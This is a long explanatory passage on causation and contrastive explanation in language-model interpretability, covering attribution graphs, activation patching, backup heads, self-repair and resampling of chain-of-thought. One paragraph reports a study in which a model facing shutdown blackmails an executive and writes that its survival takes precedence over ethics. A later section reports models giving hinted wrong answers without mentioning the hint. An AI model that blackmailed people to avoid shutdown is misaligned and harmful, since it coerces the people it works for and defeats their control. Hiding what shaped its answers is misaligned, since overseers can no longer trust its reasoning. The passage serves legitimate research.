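The boulder example fails the condition about paths, because the boulder can affect the hiker's survival by hitting the hiker as well as by prompting the hiker to duck. The toy chain meets this condition, since the city affects the output only through the state. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably doesn't, because its graph for the Dallas prompt also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". These connections push in the same direction as the ones through "Texas", so nothing cancels, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

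Mueller thinks that chains of neurons, attention heads or features will usually fail Halpern's conditions. The number of paths between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the paths are unlikely to all go through one neuron in the middle. The exception is a *bottleneck*, such as the whole residual stream after a layer. Causation therefore carries along a chain of whole layers, but the links are too coarse to be informative.

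On a given prompt, the other neurons that feed into B have definite values, so any change to A gives B some definite value too. Mueller also doubts that a single neuron could set B to a particular value, because so many others feed into B, but this standard is stricter than Halpern's exact conditions, which concern one context. The more serious risk is that the output barely changes. Activations are continuous numbers, so two effects will seldom cancel exactly, but as Mueller says, A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect y, while A has hardly any effect on y. Researchers then typically drop components whose effects fall below some threshold, so they treat a small effect as none.

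Scores that ignore signs have the opposite fault. In the earlier attribution graph example, "Dallas" contributed 0.2 to "Austin" through "Texas". If it also contributed −0.2 directly, the net effect would be zero, but the influence score would be 0.4. "Dallas" would stay in the graph, which is useful for understanding the mechanism, but its high score would not mean that the output depended on it.

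### Do the contrasts have to match?

Jonathan Schaffer thinks that many apparent failures of transitivity come from leaving out the contrasts. In *Causal Contextualism*, he describes a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Setting the switch to "local" causes the passengers to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but if the alternative was "express", it only causes them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. For Schaffer, a full causal claim therefore has four parts, as in "*c* rather than *c*\* causes *e* rather than *e*\*". The claim is true, roughly, if *e*\* would have happened had *c*\* happened.

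Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, set out what Schaffer infers about chains:

*c* rather than *c*\* causes *d* rather than *d*\*

*d* rather than *d*\* causes *e* rather than *e*\*

therefore *c* rather than *c*\* causes *e* rather than *e*\*

The alternative *d*\* at the end of one link has to be the alternative at the start of the next. Schaffer uses this rule to handle an example from Michael McDermott. A terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off. He presses the button with his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left forefinger, and pressing with his left forefinger caused the explosion, but it seems wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion.

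| Link | Cause rather than its alternative | Effect rather than its alternative |
|---|---|---|
| from the bite to the button | the dog bites rather than barks | he uses his left forefinger rather than his right |
| from the button to the bomb | he uses his left forefinger rather than walking away | the bomb explodes rather than staying intact |

The alternative to using his left forefinger changes from one link to the next, so the links don't form a chain. If we keep the right forefinger as the alternative, the second row becomes false, because the bomb would have exploded whichever finger he used.

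The same mistake is easy to make with a network. Suppose we replace "Dallas" with "El Paso" in the prompt and find that a different city feature becomes active. We then set the city feature to zero and find that the model no longer answers "Austin". Both effects are real, but we can't conclude that naming El Paso rather than Dallas makes a difference to the answer, because the first experiment compared one city with another and the second compared a city with no city.

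Matching the contrasts isn't always enough, however. In the boulder example, the alternative to ducking is standing upright in both links:

- The boulder falls rather than staying put, so the hiker ducks rather than standing.
- The hiker ducks rather than standing, and so survives rather than dying.

Yet the boulder's falling did not cause the hiker to survive rather than die. Similarly, in the numerical case, A being 1 rather than 0 causes B to be 1 rather than 0, which causes y to be 0 rather than −1. But neither value of A would have made y equal to −1.

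The background changes between the two links. We remove the boulder when we ask why the hiker ducked, and put it back when we ask what would have happened without ducking. Halpern mentions a form of reasoning that avoids this. If A would lead to B, and A and B together would lead to C, then A would lead to C. When we evaluate the second link with the boulder still absent, the hiker stands in safety and survives, so the link is false and the chain correctly fails there.

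Another solution is to describe the middle step more fully. If the boulder had stayed put, the hiker would have been standing with nothing coming, but the alternative that would have killed the hiker was standing in the path of a boulder. Because these alternatives differ, Schaffer's rule no longer lets us connect the two links. The rule seems to work if the middle step includes everything through which the cause can affect the outcome, which is close to Halpern's condition about paths. In a network, that middle step would again be the whole state of a layer. For smaller units, it is safer to test each link and also change the start of the chain and check the output directly.

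Montminy and Russo reject Schaffer's approach and accept the dog bite as a real failure of transitivity. Schaffer had argued that the verdict depends on the contrast, because the bite does cause the explosion if the dog was supposed to bite off the terrorist's head but took only a finger. They reply that this changes the story's circumstances as well as the contrast. They also deny that we need transitivity to understand causal histories. The bite led to the use of the left forefinger, which led to the explosion, so the bite is part of the explosion's history even though it did not cause the explosion.

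We should read a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in an attribution graph as part of the history of the answer. We need a separate experiment to find out whether naming Dallas made a difference. Mueller similarly advises reading each edge as a claim about the two nodes it joins, and assuming nothing about nodes further apart unless there is a bottleneck between them.

### Steps that the output does not reveal

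A search that measures only effects on the output will overlook an early component that affects a later one but has little effect on the output. Mueller demonstrates this with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Given a numbered list that has reached 3, the model predicts "4". Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Mueller, had already made a graph of the features responsible. One mechanism in the graph copies items from earlier in the list, and another promotes the next item in a series. The graph showed the second mechanism starting at an attention feature in layer 3 with nothing feeding into it, although earlier features must have activated it.

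Mueller repeated the search, but measured effects on the activation of that feature instead of on the output. The aim was now to explain why the feature was as active as it was, rather than why the model predicted "4". Mueller found two series of earlier steps.

| Layer | Features for numbers | Features for punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | specific numbers | all commas |
| 1 | sequences of numbers in any order | commas within lists of numbers |
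| 2 | increasing sequences of numbers | commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

The new graph shows how the model gets from individual numbers to the idea of a series. It also shows that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, although its earlier label suggested that it responded to ordered series in general.

Mueller calls this result an anecdote. It concerns one feature in one small model, and Mueller assigned the labels by hand. It's also unclear how much the original contrast contributed to the missing earlier steps. According to the main text, the original graph explained a logit difference between two possible next tokens, but according to the appendix, it explained the log-probability of the correct token, which has no particular foil. Either way, the earlier steps were missing because the search targeted the output.

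Changing the target also brings in features of doubtful value. Mueller's new graph included some that respond to numbers in a particular citation format. They probably appeared because many of the test texts contained these citations, not because the model needs them to count. Keeping every local influence would make the graph too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some of these influences and using more varied texts, so that features specific to one kind of text become less prominent. Mueller thinks components with a direct effect on the output may be enough if the aim is only to edit or shrink the model.

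### Two causes, each of them enough

Another problem arises when an effect has two causes and either would have been enough, as when lightning and a match could each have started a forest fire. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis uses that word only when the two have equally good claims to be called the cause, and uses *preemption* when one has the better claim.

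Suppose a feature B receives input from two neurons and can't rise above 1:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

Both neurons and B have the value 1. We can patch the neurons in two directions. To *remove* a cause, we start from a run in which both neurons are active and overwrite one with its value from a run in which both are inactive. To *restore* a cause, we start from the inactive run and copy in one active value. Researchers often call these noising and denoising, although neither requires random noise. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a feature that needs both neurons, B = max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1).

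| Experiment | Change in B if either neuron is enough | Change in B if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| remove A₁ | 0 | −1 |
| remove A₂ | 0 | −1 |
| remove both | −1 | −1 |
| restore A₁ | +1 | 0 |
| restore A₂ | +1 | 0 |

When either of two neurons is enough to produce an effect, removing one suggests that neither matters, and restoring one suggests that each produces the whole effect. When both are needed, the results reverse. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of the two arrangements. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommend patching in both directions, and Mueller agrees.

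Miller's definition avoids this problem because it treats the neurons like the lightning and the match. Each neuron is a partial cause, and the contrastive answer is that both were active rather than both inactive. The failure comes from testing one component at a time, which amounts to the but-for test.

Redundancy need not be this exact to mislead us. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", and the rest of the network adds −2. If the model had to choose between these two tokens, the probability of "Austin" would be 0.9997. Without one head it would be 0.953, and without both it would be 0.119. Removing one head thus lowers the probability by less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.88. The logit difference falls by 5 each time, from 8 to 3 and then to −2. This is another reason to measure logits, but it helps only with redundancy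 that arises when the model converts logits to probabilities. It doesn't help when a feature in the middle of the network reaches a level at which further input has little effect.

Two components may also look redundant because the test prompts don't distinguish them. Mueller imagines one neuron for geographical terms and another for political terms, both of which help the model predict country names. They might have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of questions, but a mix of geographical and political questions would show the difference between them.

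### When a backup takes over

In overdetermination, both causes are active. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps the other from acting. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, uses the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor is ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies. Let T be 1 if the trainee shoots, S be 1 if the supervisor shoots, and V be 1 if the victim dies:

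S = 1 − T

V = max(T, S)

| Intervention | T | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stop the trainee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| stop the trainee and hold the supervisor at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The victim would have died without the trainee's shot, but the shot still killed him. Lewis explained this by making causation transitive. The shot put a bullet in flight, and without that bullet the victim would have lived. According to *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, Lewis insisted on transitivity partly to handle preemption, but his solution also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Hitchcock instead examines one route at a time, holding the variables on every other route at their actual values, much as AC2 allows. Under this test the trainee's shot is a cause and the boulder isn't, so both cases come out right. Hitchcock concedes that the test finds no cause in a case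 of overdetermination.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the Name Movers in GPT-2, is essentially the same test, so no backup could respond. When they then removed all three Name Movers and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the Backup Name Movers made up for most of the loss. Someone relying on that removal alone might have concluded that the Name Movers were unimportant.

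Mueller says that simple removal would reveal the active cause in such a case but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete or we prevent it from responding. For example, stopping the trainee while the supervisor is free to shoot reveals nothing about either of them.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers. When they removed an attention layer, another layer compensated, which they called the *Hydra effect*. To measure such *self-repair*, we can remove a component twice, once with all later components frozen and once with them free to respond. If the logit difference falls by 2 when they are frozen and by 0.5 when they are free, the rest of the network has repaired three quarters of the loss. The frozen run is the better guide to what the component contributed on this prompt, while the free run better predicts what would happen if we deleted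 it.

Self-repair can happen without a backup component, so it can be a mistake to look for one. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from normalisation, a step in which the model rescales the final state to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing one contribution can make the state smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions. If the state's size falls from 10 to 9, each of them grows by about 11%.

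Whether we call something a preempting cause can also depend on how much detail we include when describing the case. Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, describes two cases. Jo eats a mint that contains both a stimulant and its antidote, and falls asleep at midnight, as she would have done anyway. Anna takes an amber pill, which produces a sedative in her brain and keeps a black pill from producing another. She falls asleep too. In an informal survey, people strongly denied that the mint caused Jo to fall asleep but agreed that the amber pill caused Anna to.

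Clarke then adds details to both stories until they are the same. The mint is the amber pill, the antidote is its sedative, and the stimulant works by blocking the sedative from the black pill. Learning more about the steps in between should not turn a cause into something that isn't a cause, so Clarke concludes that no coherent theory can agree with both judgements. An attention head that does the same job as a backup head while suppressing it is in the position of the amber pill. This looks like preemption in a graph that includes the backup, but may look like the boulder case in a coarser graph. Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what they changed, what they held fixed and what the model then did.

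### Searching for more than one component

Removing components in groups can reveal redundant causes, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of all sizes. Larger models have more heads, and a graph of features can have millions of candidates for removal.

Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. We find the component with the largest effect, leave it out, then find the one with the largest effect on what remains. This can reveal backups, which become visible once the component they stand in for is gone. But if we search by removal, it doesn't help with B = min(1, A₁ + A₂), because removing either neuron alone has no effect. A greedy search by restoration would find both neurons, but would have the same difficulty with a feature that needs two neurons at once.

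Mueller therefore recommends counting a component as a cause if *either* removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it strongly produces the behaviour. This catches more causes and needs only two experiments per component, but it also counts some components that did nothing on the prompt in question. Similarly, the victim dies if we make the supervisor shoot, but the supervisor did not fire in the original story. Activating a component shows only what it could do, so to explain why the model gave this answer rather than that one, we also have to check that the component was active on the original prompt and that its signal reached the output.

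A quick search can miss some causes, and Mueller argues that these errors may not be random. If a model represents some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss the more redundant kinds and give a distorted picture of how the model works. Mueller proposes building small networks with known cases of overdetermination and preemption to test which methods detect them before researchers apply those methods to large models.

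It is uncertain how often large models contain full overdetermination. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, although there were already examples of preemption. Redundancy is common, since researchers can often remove large parts of a network with little loss of performance, but this doesn't show that two active components are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller thinks that simultaneous causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect that ordinary patching can find.

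The later experiments described above don't settle the question. In the Dallas case, the direct route could not keep the answer "Austin" after the swap. The many copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found look more like overdetermination, but most of them shared a core that did nearly all the copying, so they were not separate sufficient causes.

A convincing demonstration would need at least four runs: one with both components intact, two with a different component removed each time, and one with both removed. The behaviour should occur in every run except the last. The researcher would also have to check whether either component contributes more when the other is missing. If one does, it is at least partly a backup. If each contributes the same amount as before and the behaviour still occurs, the two components overdetermine it.

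## Can the same question be put to the steps of written reasoning?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering produces a second chain of steps, made of sentences. On the toy prompt, it might write "Dallas is in Texas", then "The capital of Texas is Austin", and then answer. Each written step feeds into the computation that follows, but it doesn't have to match a step inside the network.

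Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish three things to study: how the internal representation of one thought affects that of a later one, how a written step changes the range of texts the model might go on to write, and how the steps of one fixed text depend on each other.

The foil for a written step is another sentence the model could have written at the same point. Such foils are easier to find than foils for an internal state, because we can rerun the model from that point and read what it writes.

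### Cutting the text and continuing it again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to measure how much each sentence matters. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they did the following:

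1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning. These supply the foils.
3. Cut the text just after the original sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

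importance = sum over answers *a* of p(*a* | foils) × log [p(*a* | foils) / p(*a* | sentence)]

Suppose the model answers "19" in 40% of the continuations with a foil and 80% of those with the original sentence, and answers "20" in the rest. The importance is then about 0.38, but we can't tell from this number which answer the original sentence made more likely. To explain why the model answers "19" rather than "20", we can compare the odds of "19" to "20", which rise from 2:3 with a foil to 4:1 with the original sentence.

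Earlier studies often interrupted the model after a sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations matter most by that measure. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue, plans and expressions of doubt (such as "Wait, I made a mistake") mattered more. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation eventually, whatever it writes next.

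One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is written as 110 rather than 0110, so the answer is 19. The model first pursued 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point, because it had not yet done the conversion.

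The model was undecided on these problems, so a single sentence could change the outcome. On other problems, a step often has little effect on the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cut steps from the end of correct solutions by four reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, and made the models answer from what was left. In every combination of model and benchmark, the model could on average lose more than 60% of the steps and still answer correctly. In six of the eight combinations, the median solution needed only its first step.

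### Steps that come back, and foils that do not fit

If we remove a sentence like "I should check this result", the model may write a similar one five sentences later. An important step can then look unimportant, just as an attention head can when a backup head takes over its role. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's *resilience*.

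Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario in which a model handles a company's email, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and sometimes responds with blackmail. Under simple resampling, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When the researchers removed each idea completely, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). The model's stated wish to survive is therefore a poor explanation of why it chose blackmail rather than something milder. Self-preservation could still influence the decision inside the network without appearing in the text, and Macar and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

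The choice of foil matters here as well. To see what might deter a model from blackmail, researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and the like. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. A model often ignores or overwrites a sentence it would not have written, so earlier experiments with handwritten edits may have underestimated how much the text matters.

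### One token can be enough

The outcome can depend on a single token, though a sentence is a convenient unit to study. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took one answer by GPT-3.5 to each question. At every token position, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, and generated 30 continuations from each. A *forking token* is one at which the distribution of final answers changes abruptly.

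One question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model began to write "Mia Sara", the name of an actress born on 19 June 1967. From then on, the model almost always gave the wrong answer. The natural foil for "Mia" is "Robin", which would have led to a completely different set of answers.

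Other forks are harder to explain. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether "weekly consumption" was followed by an opening bracket or the word "by", even though the bracket only introduced a detail that was unnecessary for the answer. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 27% to 63% of questions in five of their seven tasks, but in only 7% of short stories and none of the questions about coin flips. They limited each task to 30 questions because each answer required about a million tokens of further text.

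Reasoning models more recent than GPT-3.5 also have such points. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch. On problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition, 83% of its branching points fell within or right after a key reasoning step, often at a variable, a digit or an operator.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Resampling shows what the model tends to do after a change. To work out how this particular run would have gone, we also have to decide how to treat the randomness in sampling. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Suppose we want to know what it would have added if it had written "purple". If we change the word and let the model continue, it might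 write "Thanks for asking". But on another random draw it might have written that after "blue" too, so we can't tell whether the colour or the draw made the difference.

In Pearl's terms, changing the word and drawing again is an *intervention*, and a *counterfactual* also keeps the chance factors of the original run. To do this for a language model, we can separate the random part of its choice from the rest:

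next token = the token with the largest value of (logit + noise)

If the noise for each token is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. We can then record the noise, edit the text and reuse the noise with the new logits. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the noise is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. We can use log-probabilities in place of logits because the two differ only by a constant.

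| Probabilities of A and B | A's log-probability + noise | B's log-probability + noise | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original run) | −0.21 | −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.70 | A |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.62 | −0.01 | B |

Under this rule, the model switches from A to B only if the edit has made B more likely relative to A. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and reused the noise. The story stayed the same for several lines, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Since the noise was the same, the change of name must have caused the difference. Reusing the random seed would not have been enough, because the edited run starts from a longer input and the random numbers would fall on different words. They had to restore the state of the random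 number generator at every position.

Usually nobody has recorded the random noise used to sample a text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead draws the noise from the values that would have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this kind of replay to show how a student's text might have looked with a different score.

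Fixing the noise does not remove the ambiguity completely, because the answer still depends on how we assume the sampler works. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different results for counterfactuals. For example, a sampler could give each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draw a random number and choose the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and covers the range up to 0.6, B has the remaining 0.4, and the number is 0.3, so the sampler chooses A. An edit then reverses the two probabilities. If the sampler lists tokens alphabetically, A now covers the range up to 0.4 and the sampler still chooses A. If it lists the most likely token first, B covers the range up to 0.6 and the sampler chooses B. We could not tell these samplers apart by how often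 they choose each token.

The Gumbel rule also favours the original wording because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes, it always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so it is applied to different words as soon as one version is a token longer. For a long piece of reasoning, resampling is usually the better guide, especially if nearly all the continuations after the foil reach the same answer, because the assumed sampler then hardly matters.

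### One response, two prompts

Another way to avoid the problem is to generate no new text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, run the same response through the model under two different prompts and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. Any difference must come from the prompt, since the response so far is identical.

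The prompts describe real ethical disputes, and the model has to decide whether the person who wrote the account was in the wrong. One version of each prompt adds the suggestion "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered the accuracy of both models in the study, measured against the judgements of an online community. A keyword search found few responses that acknowledged the suggestion, though it may have missed some.

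| | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses found to acknowledge it, out of 500 | 4 | 113 |
| Shift recovered by patching the question and filler tokens | 16.2% | 19.3% |

To find out where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues trained a small network, the *edit module*. It reads the residual stream *h* at each position just after the middle of the model and adds a correction:

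*h*′ = *h* + F(*h*)

They trained F so that the model, given one prompt, would produce the next-token probabilities it has under the other. One set of output weights adds the effect of the suggestion and another removes it. They measure success by how much of the original divergence disappears:

recovery = 1 − (divergence that remains after the edits / divergence without edits)

For DeepSeek, the module recovered 47.8% of the shift in output. A module trained instead to reproduce the other prompt's activations matched them more closely but recovered only 20.4%. For Gemma, that alternative could make the output worse than no edit. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, which is a reason to judge an internal foil by its effect on the model's behaviour.

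The researchers then estimated how much each correction contributed. To check some of the estimates, they removed the five highest-scoring corrections and five random ones in each response, one at a time. The median correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, but it was lower when they included every token in a few responses.

Words like "analyze" or "answer" seldom had high scores. The highest-scoring tokens were often words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", and *filler tokens* such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents scored in the top 5% of tokens in their response.

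The edit module is an addition to the model, so these scores are only a guide to where to look. Im and colleagues tested them by patching activations between the two prompts in the original model. In Gemma, where filler tokens mattered more than the question, patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% of the shift. In DeepSeek, where the question mattered more, patching the question alone recovered 11.3%. Patching both gave the figures in the table, about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. Patching both also changed the wording. In one case, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, where it would otherwise have favored "suspicious".

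The question's role is not so surprising, because its tokens come immediately after the suggestion in the prompt and are the first that can take up information from it. The filler tokens are the more interesting result, because nobody reading the response would look for the suggestion's influence in an indent. But patching both groups of tokens leaves more than 80% of the shift unexplained, and the study covers only one suggestion and two fairly small models.

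A suggestion can also change the answer indirectly, by changing what the model writes early on, but holding the response fixed excludes this route by design. Macar and colleagues tested this route using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They took 40 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the first part of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model ended with the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The hint therefore influenced the answer through the text, although no sentence mentioned it. Both routes exist, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't say which has the larger effect.

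### Graphs drawn over the text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw a graph whose nodes are pieces of text instead of the features used in the attribution graphs described earlier. Edges run from the prompt and earlier output to later output. They take the edge weights from an existing attribution method, set negative weights to zero, and scale the rest so that the weights of the edges arriving at each node add up to 1. They then add up influence along all paths with essentially the same formula that Ameisen and colleagues use for features.

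This improves on methods that trace an answer directly to the prompt and ignore the reasoning in between. In word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the graph spread credit more evenly over the sentences that mattered, and coverage of those sentences improved by 40% on average. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

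The graph also has no foil. We could supply one by starting from an attribution method that explains the logit difference between two answers. But a sentence that favoured the foil would then have a negative weight, and the method would delete it. If the model wrote "Oakland is in California" and still answered "Austin", the graph could not show that this sentence had favoured "Sacramento".

Wei and colleagues use a method that can keep such opposing influences. They remove one step of a fixed text at a time, measure how the probability of each later step changes, and fit an equation in which every earlier step adds or subtracts a fixed amount. This takes far less computation than resampling. But such an equation can't represent two steps that are each sufficient on their own, so the method has the same difficulty with overdetermination as removing single components.

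### When a written contrast reaches the internal chain

What a written step reveals depends first on whether the model had already settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before another model could tell it from the text. A contrast between two sentences written after that point may explain the wording, but it is unlikely to explain the answer. On difficult science questions, the text matched the activations more closely. Sentences in which the model changed course appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. This suggests that such sentences reflect real changes inside the model, but it doesn't establish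 whether the sentence caused the shift or the reverse.

Resampling can establish that a sentence affected what came later, but it shows much less about why the model wrote that sentence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees to choose a secret number and replies only "DONE". Asked later for the number, it answers "7". In another run it might answer "4". If the text was the same in both runs up to that point, the model's internal state was too, so the two runs can't have contained different secret numbers. The random draw used to pick the answer explains why the model gave "7" rather than "4", and the model's internal steps differ only after that draw.

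The network may also contain information about an answer that it never writes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a finding by Mehrafarin and others that activations from a piece of reasoning can lead a model to the correct answer even when the reasoning ended in a wrong one. A model that writes a wrong answer may therefore have had access to the right one, without necessarily having considered and rejected it. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a signal about an unused alternative may mean that the model worked the alternative out, or only that its activations contain facts from which a decoder can reconstruct it.

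To connect the two chains, we need to intervene on both. Suppose the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and answers "Austin". We can replace that sentence with "Dallas is in Oklahoma", a mistake the model sometimes makes, and see whether the answer becomes "Oklahoma City". If it does, the later computation takes the state from the text. We can then restore the original sentence and patch in only the activations at "Oklahoma", to check that the model is using the state written there rather than reacting to some other effect of the change. If the answer stays "Austin" after we change the sentence, the model may have worked out the state again from "Dallas" in the prompt, or noticed the mistake. In that case the original written step was true and relevant, but the model did not need it.

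## Do contrastive explanations help people understand a model?

A contrastive explanation of a model can be accurate without helping anyone understand the model. Miller recommended contrastive explanations largely because of how people explain things to one another, so they need to be tested on people as well as on networks. In the usual test, people predict what a model will do, with or without an explanation.

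Earlier tests of this kind, which used explanations without a foil, had mostly disappointing results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared several methods on text and tables of data. Only LIME clearly improved people's predictions of the model's output, and only for tables. LIME scores the importance of each input feature. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the examples and see how the model's prediction and the explanation changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, even for a simple linear model.

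### Guessing GPT-2's next word

Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive methods on ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw the beginning of a sentence, two possible next words and, in most cases, an explanation that highlighted the influential words in colour. The student guessed which word GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted, then said whether the explanation had helped. Half of the 20 word pairs tested grammar, such as "herself" and "himself", and the other half were words that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 judgements. GPT-2's choice matched the original text in half of the cases, so a student who always picked the word from the original text would have scored 50%.

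| Explanation | All judgements | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points with gradients and 1.5 with erasure. If the five conditions had equal shares of the judgements, these gains amount to 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800. Yin and Neubig also used a regression that allowed for differences between students and between word pairs, and estimated the overall effect at 1.5 points (p = 0.050), right at the usual threshold for significance. A direct comparison of the percentages would not have been close to significant.

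It is also unclear whether the gain came from cases where GPT-2 was right or wrong. In the table, the foil helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, but in the regression, it had an effect when GPT-2 was right (2.6 points, p = 0.005) and no significant effect when GPT-2 was wrong (p = 0.46).

When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did about as well as chance, with or without a foil. Each of these cells had about 400 judgements, so even 52.3% is well within the range expected from guessing. This is a serious weakness, because people most need an explanation when the model is wrong. When it behaves sensibly, they can often predict its output by expecting a sensible continuation, without knowing anything about how it works.

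The foil had a much larger effect on opinions than on accuracy. With it, the share of erasure explanations that students called useful rose by 18 points. Students had some sense of when an explanation helped. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.5% of the time when they called the explanation useful and 53.7% of the time when they did not.

The students saw an explanation of the prediction they were trying to guess. The highlighting depends on which word GPT-2 chose, so it could partly give away the answer, although Yin and Neubig think this is hard to exploit. The experiment therefore tests whether people can read an explanation of one prediction, not whether they learn something about GPT-2 that they could apply to a new sentence.

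### Do people explain by contrast?

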